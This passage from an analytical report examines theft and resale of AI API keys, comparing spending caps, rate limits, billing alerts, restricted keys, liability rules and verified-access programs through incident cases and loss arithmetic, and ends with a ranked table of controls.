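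The ranking of the controls depends on how fast the thief uses the key. Thieves ran up about $1,200 of usage an hour on METR's stolen key for three weeks, so even the lower rate limit in the example would not have slowed them. A $10,000 cap would have stopped them in less than nine hours, but METR could not have set one because the model's developer had no way at the time to limit spending on keys like this one.

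### Caps and prepaid balances

A hard spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft, but customers usually have to turn it on. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, traffic continues past a customer's monthly limit unless the customer also turns on enforcement. The limit can cover an organisation or a single project, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists a limit for a single key. An owner can therefore give an experiment a small budget without risking an interruption to the main product.

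OpenAI customers couldn't rely on this protection for part of 2026. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, writes that OpenAI removed hard caps earlier in the year and restored them on July 22. In the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected*, a developer set a $1 limit on a test project, went over it, and got a warning email but no interruption. Baker argues that customers shouldn't depend on a control that the seller can withdraw. His employer, Torii, sells software management tools, but the objection seems fair.

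Prepayment works like a cap if the account can't refill itself. Google's *Billing* explains that new Gemini customers pay in advance by default, can buy at most $5,000 of credit and lose service on every key when the balance reaches zero. OpenAI also puts new API accounts on prepayment. However, OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* shows that automatic reload is on by default when a customer first buys credit, while a monthly limit on reloads is optional. The cap is then

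*C* = current balance + reloads still allowed this month

A customer with a $50 balance and a $200 monthly reload limit can lose about $250. Without the reload limit, the loss can grow until the card is declined or the account reaches the provider's own limit.

Most of these caps have two weaknesses. They reset each month, so a thief can start again if nobody has revoked the key. And someone who steals an administrator's account, rather than a key, may be able to change the settings. Unit 42 lists removing billing limits and disabling alerts among what attackers do with privileged developer accounts. In one incident Sugue describes, the intruder kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud, which would also get around a cap on any single key.

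A limit set by the provider is harder for an intruder to remove than one set by the customer. Providers could also delay large increases to the limit by a day and notify every administrator, as some banks do when a customer adds a new payee. The delay would annoy a company that suddenly needs more capacity, but an intruder would have to stay undetected for another day.

Spending caps can seriously harm honest customers. When a Google customer's billing account reaches its cap, Google pauses Gemini for all of that customer's projects until the first of the next month. A shop that runs its customer service on Gemini might prefer an unexpected bill to three weeks without Gemini. Owners who think this way will set their caps far above their normal use, and a thief can use the difference.

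### What customers get if they change nothing

Many customers never adjust these settings, so the defaults matter a great deal.

| Provider | In place by default | What the customer must set | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Prepayment for new users; monthly ceilings from $250 to $100,000 or more | Lower caps for each project | Delay of about ten minutes; no caps for customers who pay by invoice |
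| OpenAI | Prepayment for new accounts; monthly ceilings from $100 to $200,000 | Enforced caps for an organisation, project or key | Automatic reload starts switched on |
| Anthropic | A monthly ceiling that depends on the customer's tier | Lower caps for an organisation or workspace | A customer who sets nothing has only the tier's ceiling |
| AWS, Bedrock | Limits on tokens per minute; detection of unusual spending | Budgets, and policies that restrict models | Billing data up to 24 hours late; all models enabled |

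The ceilings rise quickly with a customer's payment history. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists a ceiling of $500 a month for customers who have bought $5 of credit and $200,000 a month for those who have bought $500. Prepaid customers still need enough credit or automatic reloads to reach the ceiling.

Google's ceilings would have only partly limited the $82,314 Gemini bill. According to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), the victim was a small company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month. Google announced its ceilings a month after the theft. A customer who has paid Google between $100 and $1,000 in total now has a ceiling of $2,000, but the company would have passed $1,000 after about six months of normal spending, and its ceiling would then have been at least $20,000. A $20,000 ceiling would have prevented about three-quarters of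 the loss, but the bill would still have been more than 100 times the usual one.

A default spending limit based on recent use would be tighter. If Google had stopped the account at five times its normal monthly spending, the company would have lost about $900, plus whatever the thief spent before the stop took effect. Growing companies would hit such a limit more often and would need a quick, secure way to raise it.

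Automatic limit increases can also help the thief. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* says the company moves customers to higher tiers as their spending grows. If charges to the owner's card keep going through, a thief's usage could presumably count towards the next tier. Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* says customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones, and stolen usage could push an account past that point too.

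Google's caps also don't cover many of the customers who could lose the most. Large companies often pay by invoice, and according to Google's billing guide, neither its own ceilings nor customers' project caps apply to invoiced accounts.

Google has made another default less useful to resellers of free credits. Since March 2026, new Google Cloud customers have been unable to spend their $300 welcome credit on the Gemini API. For Gemini resellers, this cuts *C* on a fake account's welcome credit from $300 to zero, while honest newcomers can still spend the credit on other services.

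### Rate limits buy time

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens a customer can use per minute or day. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw criminals send nearly 200,000 requests through a company's AI account in two minutes. That is almost 1,700 a second, roughly 100 times the average speed in Google's eight-hour case. CrowdStrike counted requests sent, many of which the provider may have refused. If the provider had served them all at five cents each, they would have cost nearly $10,000.

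Slowing a theft like this gives the owner time to respond. But the loss is *u* × *T*, so a rate limit without a cap or revocation only delays the loss. The thieves in the METR case used far less per hour than the intruder in the Google case, but the loss was more than half as large because they had three weeks.

A lower rate limit also makes a relay hold more keys at the same time:

keys needed at once = customers' peak usage per hour ÷ usage each key allows per hour

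If a relay's customers use $5,000 of inference in the busiest hour, one key that allows $125,000 an hour is enough. If each key allows only $500 an hour, the relay needs ten. Operators already run account pools and the software to manage them, so the difficulty is mostly in getting the ten keys. A cap, by contrast, uses up keys, so the operator must keep finding new ones.

Tight rate limits hinder honest users whose work comes in bursts, such as a company that processes a month's documents overnight. They also generate errors that people learn to ignore. METR's staff saw so many rate-limit errors during legitimate tests that more would not have alarmed them.

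### Why alerts often arrive too late

An alert helps only if the whole chain behind it is fast:

*T* = delay in the data + time until somebody reads the alert + time to find and disable the credential

AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The article describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10–15 a month. Attackers took its access keys from a cloud server and ran up $14,000 of Claude usage in one day, so an alert based on billing data could have arrived after the entire loss. The agency had expected its chatbot to cost less than $100. At the attackers' average rate of spending, a $100 hard cap would have stopped them in about ten minutes.

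The Register reported in May 2026 that AWS's anomaly detection had missed a $30,141 Bedrock bill. The tool sends an alert when a customer's spending departs unexpectedly from its usual pattern. In August, AWS (2026) extended it to other companies' models on Bedrock, including Claude, with no setup required. If the $30,141 was spent on one of those models, the tool might have missed it because it did not yet cover them.

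The extension doesn't necessarily make alerts faster, because the tool still monitors spending. beSharp's *Your AWS Bill Is Not an Observability Tool* describes a customer who set a $100 budget alarm and got the first alert when the total was already $56,000. The total came from a metering fault rather than theft, but a thief would benefit from the same delay.

InfoQ recommends monitoring model calls rather than spending, because AWS logs each call within minutes but may not show its cost until the next day. This works well for an account that normally makes no calls, but is harder for a customer with irregular usage. METR's large tests made big jumps in usage look normal, and because nobody was paying for the tokens, there was no bill that might have led someone to investigate. After the theft, METR added spending alerts where possible and removed alerts that were mostly noise.

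A provider can shorten *T* much more by acting on the alert itself. It could pause a key whose usage jumps to 50 times its normal level and ask an administrator to confirm the usage before restoring it. A false alarm would then interrupt the customer's service, so providers may prefer to send an email.

### Keys that do less

The agency's keys had full access to Bedrock, although its chatbot needed only Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. InfoQ notes that in 2025 AWS stopped requiring customers to enable each model, so every model was available by default. The thief could still have used a key limited to Haiku, but a relay selling access to the best models would have had little interest in it. If the allowed model costs a fifth as much per token, the same number of tokens produces a fifth of the bill.

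Restricting a key to certain network addresses can have a larger effect. A relay that copies the key to its own server can't use it, so *V* falls to zero. The restriction fails if the intruder also controls a machine at an allowed address. The thieves in the METR case had kept their access to the researcher's server and could perhaps have sent their requests through it, but they would then have depended on that one machine, which METR could switch off.

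Okta recommends restricting the IP addresses a key can be used from and capping its usage. Few owners will complain if their keys can't reach models they don't use, but address restrictions take more work. Programs that run on laptops or on constantly changing cloud machines may have no fixed address to list, so providers can't easily turn on address restrictions for everyone. Thieves can skip restricted keys as long as most keys are unrestricted.

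### Who pays for fraudulent use

Providers control the defaults, how quickly billing data updates and how soon a cap takes effect. How much they spend on improving these controls depends partly on who loses money when a key is stolen. Unit 42 writes that victims have "very little recourse" to recover the charges. Tech Newsday reports that Google had not reduced the Mexican company's bill by early March 2026.

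Victims sometimes get their bills reduced. InfoQ describes a customer whose own AI agent rented far too many machines and ran up a $6,531 bill, which AWS reduced to $1,894. That case involved overspending rather than theft, and nobody seems to have published how often providers forgive charges for stolen usage or how much they write off.

A short calculation shows why that share matters. Let *s* be the share of the bill that the provider forgives and *c* its cost of supplying a dollar's worth of usage at list price:

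provider's gain or loss = (1 − *s* − *c*) × *V*

In the earlier illustration, supplying a dollar of usage costs the provider 40 cents, so it loses money on the theft only if it forgives more than 60% of the bill. If it forgives 30%, it makes 30 cents on every dollar of stolen usage.

This leaves out the loss of the customer and any bad publicity. If the provider is short of computing power, the thief may also displace customers who would have paid full price, which would bring *c* closer to 1. Even so, a provider that collects most fraudulent bills has a weaker reason to prevent theft than its customers do, and its customers can't speed up the billing system.

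By contrast, US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, which gives banks a strong reason to detect fraud quickly. But if providers forgave all charges on stolen API keys, some owners would take less care of their keys, and a dishonest owner could sell access and then report a theft.

One way to divide the loss would be to charge owners for stolen usage up to their cap and make providers pay for anything above it. This would give owners a reason to set a low cap and protect their keys, and providers a reason to enforce the cap quickly. Google, by contrast, currently charges customers for usage above the cap during the ten-minute delay.

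### When a criminal needs only a little usage

Controls that make stolen access expensive don't necessarily prevent much harm. If caps and faster revocation raised the resale ratio from 0.1 to 0.5, a fraudster who needs $20 of usage to write convincing emails would pay $10 instead of $2, and would hardly notice. But the dating studio's two weeks of messages would cost $55,000 instead of $11,000, on the earlier assumptions.

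The most dangerous requests may need very little usage. One relay customer described in Anthropic's September report drafted a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses in about an hour. A spending cap low enough to prevent that would be impractical, but a refusal might prevent it if the person can't get the same help elsewhere.

Under verified access, a provider's ordinary service refuses certain high-risk work, such as some kinds of hacking, but approved users get a version that helps with more of it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which both began in 2026, offer this to security professionals. Defenders need to study attacks, so refusing everyone would also hinder the people who repair software.

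Under this arrangement, an ordinary stolen key no longer gives access to the restricted help, so the thief has to steal from, or impersonate, a member of a much smaller group. A bought identity may be enough to open a personal account, but it is harder to fake a security company with a plausible history. The provider can also impose controls on this group that would be impractical to apply to every customer, such as keys tied to particular addresses, short-lived tokens and close monitoring.

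METR already separates its credentials in a similar way. It protects keys for unreleased models and for models without the usual safeguards more strictly than keys for public models. The thieves who used $600,000 of credits got only a key for public models. Two months later, METR learned that attackers who seemed to want money were targeting it, possibly to access frontier models. They probed its systems and tried to trick its staff, but METR found no sign that they had reached non-public data.

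That second incident also points to a drawback of verified access. Concentrating dangerous capabilities in a few accounts makes each account more valuable to steal. The resale ratio for these accounts could well exceed 1, since buyers can't get the same access at list price. A verified user could also sell access or misuse it.

Verification does not prevent harm done through ordinary requests. The dating studio's messages looked like role-play, and it would be unreasonable to allow only approved professionals to request flirtatious messages. Verification is also less effective when an open-weight model can do the same job, or when someone will settle for a weaker commercial model, as the bird flu researcher did.

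### Ranking the controls

Nobody has tested these controls against one another, so the order below is a judgement based on the cases and the arithmetic. It depends mainly on how much each control would cost resellers across the whole market, and partly on the other columns.

| Rank | Control | Cost to resellers | Burden on honest users | Ease of displacement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
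| 1 | Low hard caps, on by default | High: many more keys for the same sales | Moderate: can interrupt service | Moderate: uncapped accounts and other providers | Moderate: real bills, but no before-and-after study |
| 2 | Automatic revocation and short-lived tokens | High for leaked keys | Moderate: software must handle replacements | Moderate: sessions and administrator accounts | Moderate: many leaked keys otherwise work for months |
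| 3 | Keys restricted by address or model | High for a copied key | Low for models, higher for addresses | Easy while most keys are unrestricted | Weak: clear mechanism, no measured effect |
| 4 | Smaller free credits, or credits that exclude models | High for credit resellers, none for thieves | Low to moderate | Easy while rivals offer credits | Weak: mostly arithmetic |
| 5 | Device-bound sessions | High for stolen sessions, none for API keys | Low | Easy: API keys | Weak: few services use them yet |
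| 6 | Rate limits | Moderate: more keys at once | Moderate for irregular work | Easy: larger account pools | Weak: mostly arithmetic |
| 7 | Arrests and lawsuits | High for those caught, low for most | Low | Easy across borders | Weak: a few closures after one arrest |
| 8 | Sign-up and identity checks | High against small credits, low against subscriptions | High | Easy: bought identities | Mixed: raised account prices, no visible rise in relay prices |
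| 9 | Alerts that only notify the owner | Low to moderate | Low | Easy: faster thefts | Moderate: several alerts came too late |
| 10 | Banning accounts one at a time | Low | Low | Very easy | Moderate: operators replaced accounts within days |
| Unranked | Verified access | Low for ordinary resale, possibly high for dangerous use | High for a few specialists | Moderate: weaker or open-weight models | Weak: little experience so far |

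Caps rank above automatic revocation because they work even when nobody has detected the theft. Their advantage is largest for keys stolen from infected computers, because scanners usually miss those keys.

The ranking of these controls depends on how a reseller gets its access. A fake account with $200 of credit can't spend more than $200, so a provider fighting Poison Claude would gain more from reducing the credit or checking new customers than from capping spending. A relay that splits subscriptions is already limited by the plan's usage allowance. Faster bans matter more for that relay than the table indicates, because they raise its break-even ratio.

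Controls at one provider also protect that provider more than they reduce theft overall, because some of the theft moves to other providers. The script that Brucato found in 2024 tested stolen credentials against ten services, so a thief who finds a low cap at one can try the next. If only Google had low caps, its customers would lose less, but thieves might use more stolen AWS access. Buyers who insist on a particular model limit this shift somewhat, but Claude is available through Anthropic, AWS and Google, and a relay will take it from whichever has the weakest controls.
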